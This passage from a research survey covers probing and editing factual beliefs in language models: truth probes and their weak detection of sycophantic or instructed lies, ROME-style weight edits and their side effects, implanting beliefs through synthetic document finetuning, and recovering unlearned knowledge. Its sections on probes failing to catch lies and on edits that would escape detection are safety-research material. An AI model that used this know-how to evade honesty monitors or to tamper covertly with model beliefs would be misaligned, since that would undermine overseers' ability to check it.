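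In this section, we say a model believes a claim if some internal state marks the claim as true across different wordings and contexts, and the model uses that state. The definition requires use because, as Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), probing relies on what information a state carries rather than whether the model uses it.

### The attribute lens

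Hernandez and colleagues also applied the LRE for a relation to hidden states other than the subject's, at any layer, and called the method an attribute lens. For a hidden state h, the reading is

D(LRE(h))

where D is the model's output head. The result ranks the whole vocabulary, so the observer has to choose a relation but doesn't need a list of possible answers. In the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", for example, one lens looked for a sport and another for a university in the same hidden states. (Bradley, a former US senator, played basketball and studied at Princeton.)

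In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the lens could find the true answer when they prompted GPT-J to give a false one. They used facts that GPT-J normally completed correctly. One kind of prompt stated "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice, then began the sentence again. The other stated the falsehood and added "Repeat exactly". They tried 11,891 prompts of each kind and applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, here "England".

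| Type of prompt | True answer first, output | True answer first, lens | True answer in top three, output | True answer in top three, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Told to repeat it | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

The lens did about as well as LREs do without bait, since their average faithfulness on GPT-J was 59%, although the two averages weight the relations differently. The bait therefore seems to have had little effect on what GPT-J associated with England. This doesn't show that the model rejected the false sentence, because the lens would probably also output "London" if the prompt were a novel set in an England governed from Oslo. The truth was also often among the model's top three predictions, so it wasn't completely hidden. GPT-J is a small model from 2021, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

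### Propositional probes

To find out how a model interprets a text, an observer needs to recover facts that appear only in that text. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) did this for short passages about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. The aim was to assemble all six triples, such as (Greg, lives in, Peru), from the hidden states of Tulu-2-13b, a 40-layer chat model.

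Separate probes first scan every token at layer 20 for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each probe has one vector for every value it can detect. It outputs the value whose vector has the highest dot product with the token's hidden state, or nothing if every dot product is below a threshold.

The method then works out which country belongs to which person by using the matching tags that models add to the hidden states of items that belong together. Feng and colleagues erased the difference between the two people's tags, which made the model about equally likely to name either country. They then shifted a name's hidden state in a direction x and a country's in a direction y, and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly. The improvement is roughly bilinear, xᵀHy, and the matrix H shows which directions match. The method needed only 50 of the 5,120 dimensions. It pairs each country,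 job and food with the name whose tag matches best.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple English templates, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the results with the answers the model gave when asked about each person. The scores below are the number of triples that are both correct and reported, divided by the number that are correct or reported.

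| Passages | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| English templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| English stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| English stories, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model fine-tuned to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The model's answers became much worse in the last three cases, but the probes' readings changed little or moderately. The model apparently still represented who lived where when it answered wrongly. This is less surprising when the model was told to answer the opposite, because it needs the right answer to follow that instruction. The fine-tuned model is a better test, although the probes recovered all six triples in only 9% of its passages.

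Biased answers were harder to correct. When a passage gave someone a gender that went against the stereotype for their job, both the model and the probes became less accurate, though the probes' accuracy fell less. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects how the model links people to attributes as well as how it answers questions. A probe can't recover the correct reading of a text if the model never formed it.

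The method also recognizes only 14 to 60 values of each type. It infers the relation from the type, so it always interprets a country as "lives in" and would not distinguish living in Peru from having left it. With three people, the similarity scores no longer clearly separated the second person from the third. Texts that describe changes pose a further problem. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B does not hold the full state of a described scene in the final token's hidden state, so an observer can't expect to find everything the model has understood in one place.

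### Probes for truth

Other probes try to read whether a model represents a whole statement as true. Burns and colleagues (2023) trained one without telling it which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe assigns them probabilities p and q, training minimizes

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving both statements 0.5. Truth meets both requirements, but so does any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has, such as being what most people would say.

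Marks and Tegmark (2023) used labelled statements instead and found a direction in the hidden states that separated true statements from false ones. Probes trained on one subject also worked on others. In October 2026, Garg used the floor-and-ceiling method to check how much of the probes' success the wording could explain. A classifier given only the words and letters of each statement was near chance on most of the datasets, but scored 0.99 and 0.97 on the two datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A high probe score on those two datasets is therefore almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

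The transfer results held up much better. When Garg trained the wording classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 0.49. The published probes scored 0.97 in the same test, for both the 13B and the 70B model. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the classifier scored 0.50 and the probes 0.96–0.99. This is good evidence that the probes detect something connected with truth. However, the classifier is a fairly weak baseline because it has no information about which words go together in other text. Barenholtz has shown how much such associations can add for places and dates, but did not test them on truth.

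Negation helps to separate truth from association, because "Paris is not in France" is false but contains the same associated names as "Paris is in France". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at each layer on simple statements without "not". From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified new statements of that kind almost perfectly, but those in layers 4 to 10 consistently labelled negated statements the wrong way round. Probes in the middle layers classified both kinds well. One explanation is that the early layers represent whether the names belong together, and the model takes "not" into account only later.

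Probes can also fail when the source of the questions changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes for medical questions mostly still worked when the register changed, such as to more formal wording, but failed on negated statements and even when moved from one set of exam questions to another.

### Truth probes and lies

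The most relevant test for safety is whether a probe works when a model says something false for a reason. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true or honest example above a randomly chosen false or dishonest one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

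Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction) worked well on the others. The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", so the feature the probes share can't simply be truth about the real world.

The same probes did barely better than chance on sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. That may be too strict, because a model that defers to someone with a PhD may no longer represent its first answer as correct, in which case there was no hidden disagreement for the probes to detect.

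They also put true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and labelled the true ones as lies because those broke the instruction. A probe for truth should therefore score near 0, and a probe for whether the model does what the user expects should score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they measured neither reliably.

A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain some general truth directions and others that apply to only one subject. An assessor would need examples of each kind of lie to find the general directions, and would still not know whether those directions covered a new kind.

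The causal results are also discouraging. Pushing the hidden states along a direction specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. The direction that works best as a readout may therefore play no role in producing truthful answers.

### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

A model may also fail to give an answer it has stored even when the prompt doesn't bait or pressure it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden knowledge by comparing how well different methods rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model and added the correct answer if it was missing. A method's score is the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which it ranks the correct answer higher.

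One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Two correct and four incorrect answers made eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, and asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five. A linear probe on the hidden states ranked all eight pairs correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first, although the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

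Across Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best method that used only the model's outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked a correct answer that the model had never generated above every incorrect one. Part of the gap may exist because the probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions, while the methods it was compared with were not.

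Calderon and colleagues studied larger models using only their answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95–98% of the facts in their original context, but without written reasoning they could not reliably recall 25–33% of the facts. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions, two of them reversed.

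Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states. That seems to describe these cases better than concealment does. Neither study gave the models a reason to hide an answer, and a model's failure to name a manufacturer is poor evidence about whether a probe would expose a lie.

### What a safety assessment would need

A readout of a model's beliefs should reflect the model's mistakes. If a model consistently treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, the readout should mark that claim as true. Most truth probes learn from labels based on what is actually true, so their developers count that result as an error. Assessors would need to test the readout on claims that the model gets wrong, and check that the readout matches the model's behavior when the model has no reason to mislead.

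The readout would also have to be more accurate than predictions based on the wording of the text, fixed word associations, or the model's answer when asked directly. It should give consistent answers when a claim is negated or rephrased, and separate what a document says from what the model would rely on outside it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) puts performance on new kinds of data ahead of accuracy on data like the training set, which is the right priority here. The new data should include lies told for reasons absent from the probe's training data, as well as long documents and conversations with many turns, where *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly.

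Finally, changing the state that the readout detects should change the model's behavior in more than one task. If an edit makes a model represent a bridge as unsafe, the model should call the bridge unsafe when asked and also choose a route that avoids it. None of the methods above has passed all these tests. Until one does, a reassuring reading would be weak evidence that a model is honest, though an alarming one could justify a closer look.

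## Changing a stored fact and what follows from it

An edit to a hidden state affects only the current prompt. Correcting a stored error permanently requires changing the model's weights, ideally without disturbing the rest of its stored knowledge. The most studied approach locates where a fact is stored and edits the weights there. The accounts of storage in earlier sections imply different effects for such an edit, so editing can also test them.

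### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located facts by damaging the input and checking which hidden states could repair the answer. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and they save all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" less likely.
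3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one clean hidden state back, at a chosen token and layer.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures how much that one state contributes to the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the MLPs at that token were held to their corrupted output, restoring hidden states in the lowest layers lost its effect, so those states must have acted through the MLPs above them. This fits the enrichment that Geva and colleagues later described.

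Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject and output its attributes, which attention then copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store any fact equally well.

### The rank-one edit

To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, turns the hidden state into a longer vector, the key k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into the MLP's output, the value v. ROME assumes that W is a lookup table, or associative memory, in which each subject's key retrieves a value containing its attributes. To move the Space Needle to Paris, an editor then has to change only one entry:

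1. Choose the key. Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the keys at the last token. Call the result k\*.
2. Choose the value. Use gradient descent to find an output v\* that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that k\* now retrieves v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

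C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, and it records which directions keys commonly use. Among all the matrices that map k\* exactly to v\*, the edited matrix fits the existing entries with the smallest squared error. The change is "rank-one", meaning it is a column multiplied by a row.

The formula also tells us what happens to everything else in the table. For another key k, the output changes by

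(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

so every other name receives some fraction of the edit, depending on how similar its key is. Suppose the Space Needle's key is (1, 1) and another name's key is (1, 0), because the first coordinate is active for most names. If C were the identity matrix, the other name would receive half the change. If C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, because keys use the first coordinate more, it receives a fifth. C reduces the leak but doesn't stop it.

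The key can't depend on later words, so in "The Space Needle is made of", the MLP outputs the new value at "Needle" before the model has processed the relation. Only the penalty in step 2 protects the other facts about the Space Needle. The edit also doesn't target the key for Paris, so there is no reason to expect the reversed fact to change.

On a standard set of 10,000 questions, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. ROME's successors mostly keep the lookup-table assumption. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts MEMIT's update to directions along which a large sample of existing keys has almost no component.

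### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. If tracing locates a fact, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is largest.

The tracing effect at a layer had almost no relationship to how well edits at that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

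These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer. But the conclusion also held when Hase and colleagues used other editing methods or measured success on reworded prompts or neighbouring facts. They then tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer when noise was added to the subject. The last of these closely imitates causal tracing, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variance.

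Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute. If so, an edit may work at layers other than those where tracing locates information about the fact during normal recall.

Later work mostly supports them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared the best layer for each fact with one fixed layer for a whole dataset. The fixed layer was usually almost as good. In the hardest case for GPT-2 XL, a set of biographies, the individual layers scored 0.89, the fixed layer 0.83 and the layer chosen by tracing 0.69. Tracing can also be unstable for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

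How well tracing predicts which layers can be edited successfully may depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was 0.98 in one model but 0.33 in the other, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had weakened. Researchers still use tracing to narrow down which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, used it on Gemma-2-2B but also compared eight bands of layers by editing 1,000 facts in each.

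Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but blame the way it locates facts. Tracing measures effects on the output, so it may favour components that extract an attribute and put it into words. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers that add the attribute to the subject's hidden state. For athletes and their sports, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy rose fastest. Fine-tuning only the MLPs in those layers produced more robust edits than editing at traced locations, especially when the question changed to multiple choice. Hase and colleagues had not measured this kind of robustness, so the two results are compatible.

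A successful edit is weak evidence of where something is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this for truthfulness in Alpaca, a model with seven billion weights. An optimized edit to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen using probes, made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the attention outputs of all layers did. But edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well, and so did edits to 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads that were edited one at a time. Truthfulness is a much broader property than one fact, but the same problem probably applies to facts, so researchers should try the same edit elsewhere before concluding that they have found where a fact is stored.

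### Ripple effects

If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, its answer about which country the tower is in should also change, but not its answer about the tower's height. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these consequences ripple effects and built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, to test them. The benchmark's questions are all within two steps of the edited fact.

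One of their examples gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The answers to four kinds of question should then change, and the answers to two other kinds should stay the same. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested MEMIT and AlphaEdit on all six kinds, using 100 edits to facts about popular entities. The scores below are averages for each kind of question, not results for Prince alone.

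| Question | After the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Should include Prince | 19% | 21% |
| What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Should include Nicholas's profession | 26% | 48% |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Should include Nicholas | 0% | 0% |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Should include Nicholas | 13% | 100% |
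| Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | Should stay the same | 7% | 100% |
| Who is Prince's mother? | Should stay the same | 22% | 60% |

The first row shows the reversal problem again, and we would expect low scores from an edit to Prince's key alone. The third row requires the model to work out that Prince founded Paisley Park Records and then look up his siblings. Prince's name isn't in the question, so the model may never produce the edited key. Zhang and colleagues' small transformers looked up the second fact of a chain in their upper layers, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit usually edit early and middle ones. An edit could therefore change the copy of a fact that the model uses in the first step but not another copy that it uses in the second. The zero may also partly reflect that models often fail such questions even without an edit.

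AlphaEdit did less well in a larger comparison from June 2026. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five methods on RippleEdits. On average, the methods changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and lost 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit was above average at changing facts, at 66.8%, but lost the most facts that should have stayed the same, at 71.2%. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to plan its edits, was best on both measures, at 68.2% and 54.5%.

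If anything, the measure of loss understates the share of known facts lost, because it counts only facts that the model got right before the edit but divides by all the facts that should have stayed the same. However, the figures come only from GPT-J, a model from 2021, and Cohen and colleagues found that larger models handled ripple effects better. They also found that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the weight edits they tested. That suggests models can often work out a fact's consequences when they can read the fact, even if changing a few weights doesn't produce those consequences.

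Some edits have no agreed set of consequences. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing the most valuable player in American basketball in 1998 from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. It is unclear whether the model should also conclude that Jordan's team missed the finals, or that Miller played for that team. Benchmarks avoid this problem by testing only simple consequences, such as that if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling.

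### Why unrelated facts change

Park, Kim and Jo also made 1,000 edits to each of three models, in batches of 100. They kept only facts that each model knew, and checked whether the edited model still answered correctly about similar subjects. After an edit to a fact about Paris, for example, a question might be about Marseille.

| Model | Method | New fact given | New fact given when reworded | Neighbouring facts kept |
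|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 76% | 74% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 97% | 89% | 31% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 92% | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98% | 95% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 83% | 84% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 97% | 92% | 43% |

AlphaEdit inserts facts more reliably, but it still loses more than half of the neighbouring ones. Older evaluations often missed this because they checked only whether the true answer remained more probable than the newly inserted one, and the model had often switched to a third answer. By that measure, AlphaEdit kept 73% of neighbouring facts in Llama 3 instead of 31%.

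According to the update formula, an edit to one name will also affect others that share part of its key, which may explain the damage to neighbouring facts. Park, Kim and Jo estimated that when Llama 3 processed neighbouring facts, 68% of MEMIT's update and 81% of AlphaEdit's acted on these shared parts. Their own method, SUIT, removes most of the shared part from the key before editing, which reduced this share to 2%. It also narrows the change to the output, and together these steps raised the proportion of neighbouring facts preserved in Llama 3 from 31% to 74%. This is good evidence that overlapping keys cause much of the damage.

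It is less clear whether edits generally do more damage to similar facts. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, argue that edits mainly disturb facts with embeddings similar to the edited fact's, including facts unconnected to it in a knowledge graph. They report that even the best method they tested severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts. But their detailed results are mixed. After 50 ROME edits to randomly chosen facts, the model's predictions worsened about equally for similar and dissimilar facts, perhaps because so many edits had damaged the whole model. Huang and colleagues found that preserved facts suffered more when their keys were close to the edited fact's key or to one another, although this is only a correlation.

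### Shattering a map

Better keys could prevent this kind of damage in a lookup table. If a model stores facts geometrically, the damage may be harder to avoid, because one position encodes many links. Nishi and colleagues tested this on a graph they designed. They arranged the same 2,048 entities in three rings, each in a different random order. Each ring had eight relations, which linked an entity to those one to four places away in either direction. A two-layer transformer learned the graph from random walks along these links.

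Before any edits, the model recalled 94–99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It was about as accurate on relations it had seen only as part of longer chains, where it had to infer, for example, one place anticlockwise from one place clockwise. Its hidden states also formed a ring in the right order.

The researchers then used ROME to insert false facts. If the correct neighbour is entity 3 and the edit substitutes the entity next to it, the edit has a distance of 1. They measured damage to the ring by calculating the distance between every pair of entities before the edit (the matrix D₀) and after it (D₁):

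R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For three entities at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, swapping the last two gives R = 0.58, although the three points are the same as before. This is intentional, because the entities are no longer where the model's other facts require them to be. The measure has a drawback, however. Doubling all the distances would give R = 1, even though the shape would be intact.

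| Distance of the edit | Average R | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −2 |
| 2 | 21 | −67 |
| 3 | 25 | −75 |
| 4 | 27 | −75 |

These figures are for a ring that the edits were not supposed to change, and the other rings had similar results. Nishi and colleagues call the effect representation shattering. Edits that corrected the model's own mistakes also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points. Across edits, R was closely related to the loss of accuracy (R² = 0.905).

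The update formula again helps explain why longer moves do more damage. When the new answer is further from the old one, v\* − Wk\* is larger, and every entity with an overlapping key receives a fraction of that change. But this can't be the whole explanation. On a ring of 2,048 entities, a move of two places should be about twice as long as a move of one, yet the accuracy loss jumped from 2 points to 67 and then levelled off. Changes may be harmless until they are large enough to confuse neighbouring entities, after which most answers are wrong. Nishi and colleagues consider their evidence for a causal link compelling but don't claim to have proved it.

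They also tested pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B, which represents the months in a circle. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements, such as that August comes eight months after January, with each answer one, two or three months too early. As the false answers moved further from the correct ones, the circle became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. A Mamba model gave similar results, and a preliminary test on countries and their cities suggested that tree-like arrangements can shatter too.

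This result is encouraging for the hypothesis, but it is much narrower evidence than the synthetic experiment. The months form one of the clearest maps in any language model, and 36 contradictory statements about the calendar could harm reasoning in other ways. The calendar experiment doesn't show that changing one person's birthplace damages a map of people.

### What the accounts of storage predict

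| Account | What an edit should do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Associative memory with unrelated keys | Change one fact and leave everything else alone, including its consequences | Single edits succeed and consequences often don't follow, but many other facts change too |
| Geometric memory | Disturb other entities on the same map, especially after long moves | Confirmed in small models trained on rings, and partly for months in Llama 3 |
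| Facts in the subject's vector, with the MLP as a selector | Change one fact cleanly if the edit is to the subject's vector | Confirmed in one-layer models |
| Bilinear relations | Carry over to reversed and dependent facts | Strong correlation in small models trained on family trees |
| Separate copies for each step of a chain | Leave the old fact in place when it comes second | Fits the zero scores on RippleEdits, which have other possible causes |

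None of these accounts explains all the results from pretrained models. Edits propagate poorly yet cause widespread damage, as if the model used a lookup table with overlapping keys and stored some facts in more than one place. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to suspect that knowledge is stored in several places. In GPT-J, tracing effects for a rule's formula and its description in words peaked in layers 2–4, while effects for instances of the rule peaked in layers 13–15. The study therefore edits both groups of layers. Given the doubts about tracing, the success of such edits is better evidence than the peaks.

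The account of MLPs as selectors is especially hard to apply because a name in a language model usually has no single embedding to edit. Editing the early MLPs might effectively edit the subject's vector, but it would also affect any other name that uses the same weights.

### Training on synthetic documents

Nishi and colleagues suggest that the field may need to rethink locating and editing, and mention training on synthetic documents as a promising alternative. Anthropic researchers described this method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). A language model generates many varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat the new fact as true. The target model is then trained on them as it would be on ordinary text.

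This requires no assumption about where the model stores the fact. The documents can also state the fact in both directions and spell out its consequences, so the model doesn't have to infer them from a single changed association. The reversal curse suggests that stating both directions is important.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined how deeply models believe facts implanted in this way. It tested whether an implanted fact influenced answers several steps away, such as rough numerical estimates, and whether the model kept to the fact when asked to scrutinize its own answer or when a user challenged it. It also used linear probes to compare the fact with knowledge the model had learned normally. Prompting and direct weight edits failed to produce deep belief by these standards, while training on synthetic documents often succeeded. However, facts that contradicted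 basic knowledge of the world remained brittle, and the probes could distinguish them from normally learned knowledge.

These tests are close to the previous section's definition of belief, since they check whether the model uses the fact across contexts as well as whether the fact can be read from its internal state. The exceptions make sense if facts support one another, because a new fact that conflicts with thousands of others lacks that support, however many documents assert it.

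### Correcting a belief and removing one

Correcting a belief and removing one are different safety tasks. If a model has an outdated fact about which chemicals are dangerous to mix, the correction has to carry over to every question where it matters. To remove knowledge of how to make a weapon, developers also have to make sure the model can't recover it, and a new answer to the original question is poor evidence that it can't.

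Guo and colleagues tested whether edited-out facts could be recovered in Gemma and Llama models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They edited the models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, retrained them on the true sports of half of those athletes, and then asked about the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly removed facts when the edits had targeted components chosen by causal tracing, but about 20% when they had targeted the layers that add the sport to the athlete's hidden state. Some of the recovered answers could be guesses, since there were only three sports.

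Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by tracing, a probe trained on other athletes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. The edits had changed the model's output but not much of what it represented. After edits to the lookup layers, probes could recover much less of the old information, though some remained in the earliest layers.

Whether retraining restores the original facts also depends on how they are related. After Guo and colleagues changed every basketball player's sport to golf, retraining the model on the original sport of half the players restored it for the rest, whichever components they had edited, because the model could infer the pattern. For a mixed set of unrelated facts, retraining restored almost nothing after any of the edits. Dangerous knowledge is probably closer to the first case, since its parts tend to explain one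 another. An attacker who can fine-tune the model might therefore need only some of the facts to recover the rest.

Implanting a false belief with synthetic documents could make a model give harmless but wrong instructions. That might be useful, but the true information may remain in the model even if the false belief is deeply implanted. Developers would need to run the same recovery tests on the model, and accept that the false belief could also affect its answers to legitimate questions.

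The same methods could be used to tamper with a model, so a safety assessor may want to know whether someone has edited it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's rank-one change leaves a pattern in the rows of the edited matrix, which can help identify the edited layer and even the relation in the edited fact. But training on documents changes many weights slightly, so a search for one unusual matrix would probably miss an edit made that way.
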